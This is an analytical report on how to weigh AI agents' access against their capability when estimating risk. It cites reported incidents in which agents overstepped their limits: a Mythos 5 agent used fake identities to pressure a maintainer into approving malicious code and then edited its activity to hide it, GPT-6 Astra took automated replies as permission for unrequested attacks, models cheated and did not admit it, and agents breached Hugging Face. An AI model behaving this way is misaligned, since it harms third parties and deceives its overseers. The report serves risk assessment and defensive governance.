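AISI had not planted any route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design and found no complete route. If that account is right, a permission graph drawn by experts would have had no path from the starting machine to the research systems. The two Astra models found a route by forming hypotheses, running experiments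 and building their own tools.

A configuration error also gave the models wider starting access than AISI intended. They could reach internal systems directly, so the results do not show that they could have got in from outside. But the error was in the network itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same access, and it still failed. In the next version, AISI plans to test models starting both outside and inside the network, which would show how much the starting access matters to each model.

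Zero Energy was easier than many real targets in other ways. It had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' own defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a caution from the NCSC's Peter Haigh that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Bigger budgets or better supporting software might improve them. They might also improve the results of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose failures do not prove that it could never succeed.

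### Unforeseen uses of an internet connection

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing used a real internet connection in ways AISI had not foreseen. It had given them the connection so that they could download tools for a hacking exercise, which it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The totals AISI gives imply this breakdown:

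| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

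Opening an account, posting a comment and sending a message are all ordinary uses of an internet connection. The agent did not need to break out of its sandbox, and AISI says no agent tried to. An inventory entry reading "internet access, for downloading tools" would have correctly described the connection's purpose but omitted much of what it allowed.

The breakdown by model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise and instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, which later agents found and used. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort. The nine runs out of 43 therefore do not show that Mythos 5 would behave this way about a fifth of the time.

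The task also pushed the agents towards unusual methods. In some runs, an error in the instructions led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting on outside systems. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI's explanation of its decision supports the objection more directly than the counts do. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The unchanged access policy became unsafe as the models improved.

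An agent can learn more from reading the contents of a sandbox than its builders expect. In April 2026, AISI reported placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI's summary does not compare models, so it is unclear how much of this depended on capability. The result still suggests that assessors should consider what an agent could infer from everything it can read, as well as what each file contains.

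### Getting people to act

A human reviewer's refusal stopped the worst attempt in July. AISI later simulated this kind of attack and reported the simulation on 28 September. The agents had no internet access, and the people and software projects they could contact were simulated. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, GPT-6 Astra read a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, then proposed attacking software outside the scope of the test. The model then used invented contributors to win a reviewer's trust and get malicious code approved.

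According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested supply chain attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed one.

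These rates mix capability with propensity, because an agent has to attempt an attack before it can succeed:

completion rate = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

The completion rates alone do not show whether Astra tried the attack more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or succeeded more often when it tried. A model would complete the attack in 30% of runs if it tried in 90% of them and succeeded in a third of those attempts, or if it tried in 30% and always succeeded.

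Astra's requests for permission make its propensity even harder to judge. It often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. A company could consider asking a safer habit, but only if someone reads the request and can refuse it.

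A simulated reviewer may also be easier to fool than a real one, and AISI warns that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a simulation. The most relevant work on persuading real people is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and Oxford. Using only conversation, the AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A few months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had summarised the experimental evidence more cautiously, writing that AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people.

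These findings matter most for setting A, where the model has no tools. A model that can talk strangers into giving away money might well talk a bookkeeper into approving an invoice. But a bookkeeper, unlike someone deciding whether to donate, has supplier records and a professional duty to check them. The experiments also compared AI with people, so they show that conversation is a powerful affordance for a good model, but not how quickly its power grows from one model to the next.

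### Two break-ins at real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's internal cybersecurity tests and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed its agents were responsible.

The other case occurred in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed this in September.

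Neither incident included a weaker model with the same access, so we can't tell from them how much capability contributed. The Hugging Face breach still fits the objection better than AISI's July runs do. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while OpenAI had meant to contain its agents. An assessor who listed only the access OpenAI intended to grant would have left out Hugging Face.

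Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, as telling his staff to remember the breach as "the first true AI safety incident." This reaction from a competitor shows that specialists saw something new in an agent that got out of its test and into another company's systems, but it isn't evidence about what caused the breach.

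### Speed and numbers

Zero Energy also shows how speed alone can change a risk. Both Astra models reached the goal every time, so their pass rates were the same, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was nearly three times as fast. Suppose a company takes two days to notice an intruder. GPT-6 Astra's median run, at 42.6 hours, would finish about five hours before the company noticed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would finish more than 32 hours before, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

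Lower costs allow more attempts. At each model's median cost per run, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs by GPT-6 Astra or 59 by GPT-6.2 Astra. A limit that usually withstands one attempt may fail against dozens, particularly if the agents learn from one another, as some did in July.

The Hugging Face attack involved far more agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. An assessment of one agent's access would not have covered what the others could contribute. Spera's problem of combined permissions applies here too, with the permissions spread across hundreds of agents.

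*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that fairly limited systems can be difficult to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. Robodebt, which used a single averaging rule, fits this argument.

The bank's daily limit in setting C holds however fast the assistant works. But if the bank sets the limit for each agent rather than for the account, ten copies of the assistant could make 500 payments and send out $5 million a day.

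### Safeguards, propensity and starting access

AISI switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. The public versions of these models have those filters, so the test results may overstate what an ordinary customer's agent would do. The software developer Simon Willison found the July incident "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined disabled filters with an open connection.

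This is a good reason not to apply AISI's percentages to released products, but it does not explain the differences between models. AISI disabled the filters throughout the July exercise, yet 44 runs by five other models produced no unsanctioned actions. Filters also give no protection when an attacker runs a model that never had them. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. Filters can hinder defenders too. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the July attack after American models' restrictions got in the way.

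Differences in propensity are a more serious problem for the objection. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, but in July it took unsanctioned actions in 1 of 35 runs, compared with 9 of 43 for Mythos 5. If capability alone determined what agents did with their access, GPT-5.6 Sol should have taken such actions more often than Mythos 5. The comparison is rough, because The Last Ones measures only one kind of skill and the July runs influenced one another. Still, an assessor who ranked these two models by capability would have misjudged which one needed tighter restrictions on its connection.

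OpenAI reports that in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found that Astra completed far more unrequested attacks. Both findings can be right, because Astra might break rules less often on average but more often, or more successfully, in the situation AISI built. OpenAI acknowledges in a change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

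Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as taking out-of-scope or prohibited actions to achieve a task's goal. Axios reports a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also reports that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so an assessor cannot learn an agent's propensity to cheat by questioning it.

The last reply is that the agents in most of these cases started with wide access. AISI's July agents had the open internet. In the simulated networks, every agent began with a connection to the company it was supposed to attack, and in Zero Energy that connection reached further than AISI had planned. Anthropic's models also got into real systems through a connection that nobody knew was open. These cases mostly show capable models doing more with wide access, and they are weaker evidence of what a capable model could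 do with a few tightly limited tools and no route to a network.

### How much of the objection survives

The objection is correct that access cannot be rated without considering the model. The clearest evidence is Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and two newer models always succeeded, apparently from the same starting point. An assessor who had approved that access after testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to withdraw the approval when a newer model replaced it.

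Access still matters. In the September simulation, GPT-6 Astra deceived reviewers and delivered malicious code, but no real software project was harmed because the agent could not reach one. In July, a model with an open connection tried much the same thing on real people. The models were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but access plainly explains why real people were at risk only in July.

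How far a limit survives an upgrade depends on the route:

| Route | What a better model changes | Limit least affected by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Combining permitted actions | How many harmful combinations it finds | A cap on total effect, such as total spending |
| Getting people to act | How often people do what it suggests | A check against records the agent cannot influence |
| Obtaining further access | Which passwords and flaws it finds and uses | The absence of any connection, if testing confirms it |
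| Speed and numbers | How much happens before anyone notices | A cap that covers all agents together |

The third row is the least secure. A spending cap needs only one piece of the bank's software to work correctly, and the assessor can test it directly. But a barrier between an agent and a network may depend on many pieces of software, and a better model may find a flaw in any of them that the previous model and the assessor both missed.

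When the company upgrades the model in setting C, it therefore wouldn't need to repeat its test of the bank's $10,000 limit unless the new model could reach the bank's settings. It would need to repeat the search for ways around the limits, using the new model in a test copy with no outside connection. If the new model finds the password that the old one overlooked, the company should change the password before installing the upgrade.

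## Combining access and capability in one estimate of risk

Suppose the company in setting C can choose between two models for its accounts assistant. The weaker one makes more mistakes, and the stronger one is more likely to find a way past the bank's limits. Both models would have the same permissions, so comparing permissions doesn't help the company choose, and a capability score would only show which model is stronger. The company needs an estimate that includes both access and capability. The usual estimate is expected harm, which is the average loss if the coming month were repeated many times.

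### The expected-harm formula

Let R be the set of everything the agent could do in a month, including what it could do with further access it managed to obtain. Each item x in the set is a whole course of action, such as paying every invoice correctly or sending 100 payments to a fraudster. Many small payments therefore count once, with their total loss. Then:

expected harm = the sum, over every x in R, of P(x) × H(x)

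P(x) is the probability that the agent takes course of action x during the month, and H(x) is the resulting harm in dollars. P depends on the model's capability and propensity, who can send the agent messages, and how closely people watch it. H depends mostly on what the agent is connected to.

The probabilities add up to 1, so expected harm is a weighted average of the possible harms. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it:

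expected harm ≤ the largest H(x) in R

If R depends on access alone, the right-hand side is the maximum loss, which is the same for any model the company installs. The choice of model changes only how far the expected harm falls below that maximum. If R also depends on capability, as AISI's tests on simulated networks suggest, upgrading the model can raise the maximum even if its permissions stay the same.

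Splitting the sum in two shows which part the permissions control:

expected harm = q × L + e × M

Here q is the chance of a harmful event within the granted access, and L is the maximum loss from such an event. The chance that the agent exceeds its access and does harm is e, and M is the loss if it does. The company can work out L from the bank's limits, but q and e depend on the model. M is very uncertain because it depends on what the agent reaches after getting past the limits.

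The estimate is pessimistic because it uses L for every harmful event, and a single misplaced decimal point costs far less than the maximum. The split and the maximum loss both cover only payments.

### Two models in setting C

The maximum loss in setting C is $1,000,000. The other figures in this example are invented. The weaker model has a 2% chance each month of causing the maximum loss and no realistic chance of exceeding its access. The stronger model has a 0.5% chance of causing the maximum loss, but also a 0.1% chance of exceeding its access and causing a loss of $20 million, perhaps by reaching the bank's settings.

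| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm within granted access | 2% × $1,000,000 = $20,000 | 0.5% × $1,000,000 = $5,000 |
| Harm beyond granted access | $0 | 0.1% × $20,000,000 = $20,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| After halving the payment limit | $10,000 | $22,500 |
| After halving the chance of exceeding access instead | $20,000 | $15,000 |

The stronger model is a quarter as likely to cause an ordinary loss, but its expected harm is higher. Halving the payment limit to $5,000 removes half the weaker model's expected harm but only a tenth of the stronger model's, because most of the stronger model's risk comes from events the limit does not control. With the stronger model, the company would gain more by testing and repairing the barriers around the assistant than by lowering the limit.

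Which model has the higher expected harm depends on whether e is above or below 0.075%, or about one month in 1,333. If testers ran the stronger model through n independent simulated months and it never exceeded its access, they could be 95% confident that e was below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that e was below 0.075%, they would need about 4,000 such months without a failure, in simulations that offered the same opportunities as the real company. Few companies could run that test, so it would be more honest to give a range for e and show how the comparison changes across it.

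A rare disaster and a frequent smaller loss can also have the same expected harm. With these figures, the stronger model has about a 1.2% chance of causing the $20 million loss within a year. A company that could survive losing $1 million but not $20 million might reasonably choose the weaker model even if the stronger one had slightly lower expected harm.

### Why risk can fall and then rise with capability

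As a model improves, q may fall because the model makes fewer mistakes, while e may rise because it gets better at finding passwords and software flaws. The first change reduces expected harm and the second increases it. This can be shown by adding three more invented models to the example, with the same access throughout:

| Model, from weakest to strongest | Chance of ordinary loss | Chance of exceeding access | Expected harm | Share removed by halving the payment limit |
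|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0% | $40,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | $20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.01% | $12,000 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.1% | $25,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.5% | $102,500 | 1% |

Expected harm is lowest with model 3. After model 3, each improvement reduces the expected harm from mistakes by less than it increases the expected harm from the agent exceeding its access. A company that had upgraded from model 1 to model 3 would have good evidence that better models are safer, but the next upgrade would double its risk.

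The pattern is possible but not inevitable. These figures don't come from a real agent, and the rise depends on propensity as well as skill. A developer might train a more capable model to stop at its limits so reliably that e falls. In AISI's July runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took far fewer unsanctioned actions than Mythos 5, so ranking models by unsanctioned actions can give a different order from ranking them by capability. A fall in e is not guaranteed either, because a more capable model that chose to commit fraud would be better at it.

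Better barriers can delay the rise. If the company removed every route to the bank's settings, e might stay near zero for several more upgrades.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the higher score

Many assessors do not have probabilities or dollar figures. They have a score for access and a score for capability, and they need a rule for combining them. The three simplest rules treat these agents quite differently:

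| Agent | Access, 1 to 5 | Capability, 1 to 5 | Sum | Product | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trading router with a live market connection | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Very capable model in a chat window | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Average model with moderate access | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Very capable model with wide access | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Adding the access and capability scores treats a step in capability as equally important at every level of access, although a better model in a chat window still can't release a payment itself. Multiplying them allows for that interaction, but it ranks an agent with average access and capability well above a router with high access and little capability, like the one that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Taking the higher of the two scores keeps the router near the top, but it ranks a very capable model with the same access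 no higher, so the ranking gives the assessor no reason to look harder at the model.

Whether to add or multiply levels of loss and probability depends partly on what the levels mean. Suppose both scales rise tenfold per level, with loss going from $1,000 at level 1 to $10 million at level 5, and probability from 0.001% to 10%. An agent at level 5 for loss and level 1 for probability has an expected loss of $10 million × 0.001% = $100. An agent at level 3 on both has the same expected loss, $100,000 × 0.1% = $100. Adding the levels gives both agents a score of 6, which matches their equal expected losses, while multiplying gives 5 and 9. Adding works here because the levels are logarithms of the quantities, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

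A capability score cannot simply replace the probability. In setting C, the more capable model has a lower chance of an ordinary loss but a higher chance of a loss beyond its access. Under all three rules, risk never falls as capability rises, so none of them could produce the dip in the table of five models.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects to a universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access, because different routes to harm depend on different factors. For example, a person can do severe harm by misusing a system that has very little autonomy, and multiplying by a low autonomy score would make that danger look small. The paper's own comparison subtracts society's capacity for control from AI capability, but the paper concedes that neither quantity has an agreed measure and treats the result as shorthand.

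### Cox's objections to risk matrices and multiplied scores

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised both methods in two 2008 papers. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* deals with tables that sort hazards by categories of probability and severity. A simple matrix for agents might put the dividing lines at a 1% monthly chance of harm and a $5 million loss. An agent below both lines would rate as low risk, one above a single line as medium and one above both as high.

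Cox showed that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks. Under the rule above, a 1.1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 90% chance of losing $4.9 million are both medium, although their expected losses are $1,100 and $4.41 million. He concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%.

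A matrix can also rank a larger risk below a smaller one. A 0.9% chance of losing $4 million has an expected loss of $36,000, yet the matrix rates it low, below the $1,100 risk. Cox found that this problem is worst when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more frequent events tend to be less severe. In that case, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The two models in setting C fit this pattern because the weaker one causes more frequent but smaller losses.

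Matrices also don't help much in deciding where to spend money on safety. In the example matrix, the weaker model is rated medium both before and after the company halves the payment limit, even though its expected harm drops from $20,000 to $10,000.

Cox's second paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, examines a formula for the risk of terrorist attacks. He objected that multiplying separate estimates ignores correlation between them. Suppose a company has two agents, one with a 1% monthly chance of losing $100,000 and the other with a 3% chance of losing $1.9 million. Multiplying the average chance, 2%, by the average loss, $1 million, gives $20,000 per agent. But the agents' expected monthly losses are $1,000 and $57,000, which average $29,000. Multiplying the averages would underestimate the risk in any company that gives its widest access to the agents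 most likely to misuse it.

He also argued that analysts should not assign a fixed probability to an intelligent opponent's actions, because the opponent adapts to the defences. His argument applies to fraudsters who write to the assistant, and perhaps to a capable model that looks for another route when one is blocked. The calculation for setting C assumed that halving the payment limit leaves e unchanged. If the lower limit stopped the assistant from finishing its work, the assistant might be more likely to look for a way round it, and the true saving could be less than $2,500.

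Cox advised using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements built into them. A matrix is still quick to use when nobody can defend a probability, and a company with hundreds of agents could reasonably use one to decide which to examine first. For the agents that matter most, estimating the risk in dollars is worth the extra work, even if the estimates are wide ranges.

### Compute and access in the EU AI Act

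Lawmakers have to combine the two factors without knowing the details of each agent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Developers can build these general-purpose models into many products. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities.

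The consolidated law in the European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in that category if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on the criteria in Annex XIII.

Those criteria include access. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists the number of users, the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to" among its examples. In its published answers on AI agents, the Commission confirms that tool use "can be decisive" when it designates a model. A model trained with less computing power could therefore enter the category partly because of its tools.

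Training compute describes only the model, so it is the same in settings A, B and C. The tools differ across the three settings, so an official applying the second route has to decide whose use of the model to consider. The company that chooses the tools is often not the developer that bears the duties.

The compute figure is also becoming a poorer guide to which models are most capable. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, making it easier for providers to contest the presumption, or basing thresholds on other factors, including capability.

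### Three sources of risk in the Code of Practice

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which is that chapter, gives the fullest official account of how to assess capability and access together.

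An appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources of risk. The affordances include access to "tools (including other AI models/systems)", computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure, as well as the number of users and the level of human oversight.

Samwald and colleagues give access a different weight at different stages:

| Stage | Role of access |
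|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Developers must consider affordances as a source of risk |
| Choosing when to run lighter tests | A change in affordances can be a trigger |
| Testing the model | Tests may assess affordances along with capabilities, propensities and effects |
| Estimating risk | Access can affect the estimated probability and severity of harm |
| Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | Tiers must use capabilities and may also use other measures |

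In the last stage, developers sort risks into tiers that "are defined in terms of model capabilities". They may also use propensities, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics". A risk estimate could account for access, but a developer could apparently write acceptable tiers that never mention it. The legal definition of systemic risk partly explains the focus on capabilities, since it requires such a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

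The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for factors such as capability improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that someone gets around. In the example for setting C, this margin would mean planning for a value of e above 0.1%.

Developers may express their estimates as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A matrix may use percentage ranges for probability and euro ranges for damage. These ranges are better than labels such as "unlikely", but Cox's objection still applies. If a cell covers a 0.1% to 1% chance of losing €1 million to €10 million, the expected loss could be from €1,000 to €100,000.

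### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly take the form of a conditional rule:

if the model's capability reaches a threshold, then apply stronger safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection.

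The condition doesn't mention access, but the tests include it. OpenAI's description of Critical in cybersecurity refers to a model equipped with tools. Testers try to estimate what a model could do with generous access, so that the result also covers customers who grant less. This works only if the tools in the test are at least as good as those customers will use. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra showed that a basic harness can hide much of what a model can do.

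A threshold also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable after the developer has applied the safeguards. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that almost no developers had defined their thresholds for acceptable risk. The Code lets developers choose their own risk tiers but requires the tiers to be measurable and set in advance. CSET welcomed this requirement because a company that has already built a model may be tempted to raise its tolerance before release.

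Some safeguards limit who may use a model, which is a different kind of access. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to vetted partners because of its skill at finding software flaws, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026). This restriction would reduce the number of people who could build an agent with the model, but not what a particular agent could reach, since a vetted partner could still connect the model to a live network.

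### Testing models before release or regulating their use

One argument for emphasising capability is that a developer can test a model once, before anyone knows what customers will do with it. Mondaq compares such a model to a jet engine that could go into many kinds of aircraft. Supervision is also easier because there are far fewer leading developers than companies running agents. Early testing matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot later withdraw copies or control what people connect them to.

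In the formula, capability tests mainly provide evidence about e, which a company cannot learn from its list of permissions. Capability thresholds therefore make more sense for harms that access limits might not contain than for ordinary losses. A developer could correctly find that the weaker model in setting C is below every dangerous-capability threshold, and the company would still have an expected loss of $20,000 a month.

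One reason to emphasise access is that customers use the same model for different things. If it drafts letters for one customer and makes payments for another, only the second needs a limit on payments, and a rule can set that limit without restricting the first.

Access limits can work even when no one knows why the agent went wrong. *AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a hidden flaw in code written by an AI. The model might have inserted the flaw deliberately, after someone tricked it, or by accident, and checking the code before it runs addresses all three causes. The post adds that when a danger has only a few causes, it may be better to work on them directly. By the same reasoning, a known route to the bank's settings should be fixed directly.

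Schuett's work on legal definitions helps to compare the options. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that laws should target the causes of particular risks instead of trying to define AI. A good definition should be easy to apply, cover neither too much nor too little, and remain useful as technology changes. None of the approaches meets all these requirements:

| | Training compute | Tested capability | Access to a named kind of tool |
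|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of application | Developers know the figure | Needs expert testing | Companies can check their own systems |
| What it covers unnecessarily | Large models that are no longer among the most advanced | Capable models with no dangerous connections | Harmless uses of the tool |
| What it misses | Smaller models with wide access | Skills that tests fail to reveal | Access that the agent obtains for itself |
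| Effect of technical progress | Needs a new threshold | Needs new tests | Needs new rules when new kinds of tool appear |

Schuett includes capabilities, such as the ability to interact physically with the environment, among the causes that laws could target. That ability depends on what a system is connected to as well as its skill, so a rule based on it would already combine access and capability.

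The EU is introducing both approaches, but on different dates. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, while most rules for high-risk uses will not apply until 2 December 2027. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028. Until then, the Act will regulate the capabilities of the most advanced models more fully than the access that companies give them.

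Neither part is likely to give the company in setting C the estimate it needs. Paying its own suppliers is unlike the usual examples of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring or running critical infrastructure, and the systemic-risk duties apply to the model's developer. The company knows its payment limits, so it can calculate L. It has to ask the developer how often the model exceeded its access in tests, with which tools and over how many runs, and then repeat some of those tests on a copy of its own system.

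## Choosing which access to grant

A company can compare sets of permissions by estimating the expected harm of each, but it still has to decide which sets to consider. The usual starting point is least privilege, the rule that programs and users get only the access their tasks need. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error.

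### Why least privilege is harder for agents

In 1975, an engineer could read a payroll program, list the files it opened and grant access to only those. An agent chooses its steps as it works. If a bookkeeper asks the accounts assistant why a supplier is complaining, the answer might be in the mailbox, the ledger or last year's bank statements. The company can grant access to all three in advance, which is more than most requests need, or grant less and accept that the assistant will sometimes get stuck.

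The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, explains why ordinary access systems don't suit agents. These systems usually give fixed permissions to one identifiable person, but an agent's needs change with the task, and it may act for several people with different rights or start further agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there.

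One solution is to grant access for a single task and let it expire. IMDA recommends permissions that last for a set time or session, that the agent cannot pass on, and that never exceed those of the person granting them. In one of its examples, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 gives its payroll agent a new authorisation every month. The human resources director specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond these limits.

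This suits payroll because the director can predict the total. For less predictable work, an agent could request access as it goes, but it may request far more than it needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, but a separate check blocked it.

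### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) turns least privilege into a series of questions. It adds deployment context, which combines what an AI system is for with where it runs, as a third factor alongside affordances and permissions. For example, an army might use one system to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets. Both have the same environment, but their uses differ, and only the target-selection system is "high-stakes".

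A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could reasonably be expected to have severe effects and complexity or little time to respond makes the malfunction likely to spread. Stix and colleagues put critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research in this category. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits.

The framework gives these steps for each factor:

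| Factor | What to do |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Decide whether it is high-stakes, then trace how a failure could spread through connected systems |
| Affordances | Ask whether the task needs each one, list every action it would allow, and use permissions to remove the harmful actions |
| Permissions | Grant the minimum, and weigh the benefit of anything wider against the loss of human oversight |

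For both affordances and permissions, the assessor should also consider whether a more advanced system could manipulate a poorly informed person into granting more.

Stix and colleagues start with access because much about dangerous capabilities is unsettled. Researchers disagree about whether a system must be able to copy itself before its ability to spread and adapt becomes dangerous. Developers also measure the same capability differently. For AI research, Anthropic's first threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Thresholds for single capabilities usually don't account for how several might combine.

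The framework concerns much larger harms than damage to a company's accounts. Stix and colleagues class the database deletion and Operator's unrequested purchase as "deviations", too minor to count as a loss of control. Almost no office agent would qualify as high-stakes, so the questions about affordances and permissions are more useful to a company. The company also needs its own measures, such as maximum loss and reversibility, because the framework does not specify how to weigh benefits against risks.

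### Auditing every widening of access

Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of every decision that widens an AI system's affordances. These depend on how many people and systems the AI deals with, its tools and supporting software, whether it trains while connected to the outside world, and its guardrails. Removing a guardrail would therefore require an audit, and so would letting ten more departments use the assistant in setting C, even with the same tools and limits. Sharkey and colleagues also recommend releasing a system in stages, with an audit before each stage.

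This approach is designed for catastrophic risks and puts safety ahead of cost. A company with dozens of agents could not afford to have outside auditors examine every new tool. It could instead ask an employee who did not build the agent to check small changes, and reserve full audits for changes that raise the maximum loss or allow irreversible actions.

An audit of decisions also misses access that nobody decided to grant, such as the internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests. A company therefore needs to check the running system against its inventory regularly, even when it has approved no changes.

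### Simple rules and what they let through

Security specialists can trace the routes an attacker might take through a system, but Khoo and colleagues warn that this is highly complex for developers without security training. Shorter rules are easier to apply, though each covers only some of the danger.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) concerns prompt injection, the attack by hidden instructions that AgentDojo tests. It names three properties:

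- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have any two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it has to run under human supervision or another reliable check. The rule therefore restricts only one of the eight possible combinations.

In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for an agent to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping private data away from it, or by having a person check any message to an untrusted recipient before the agent sends it.

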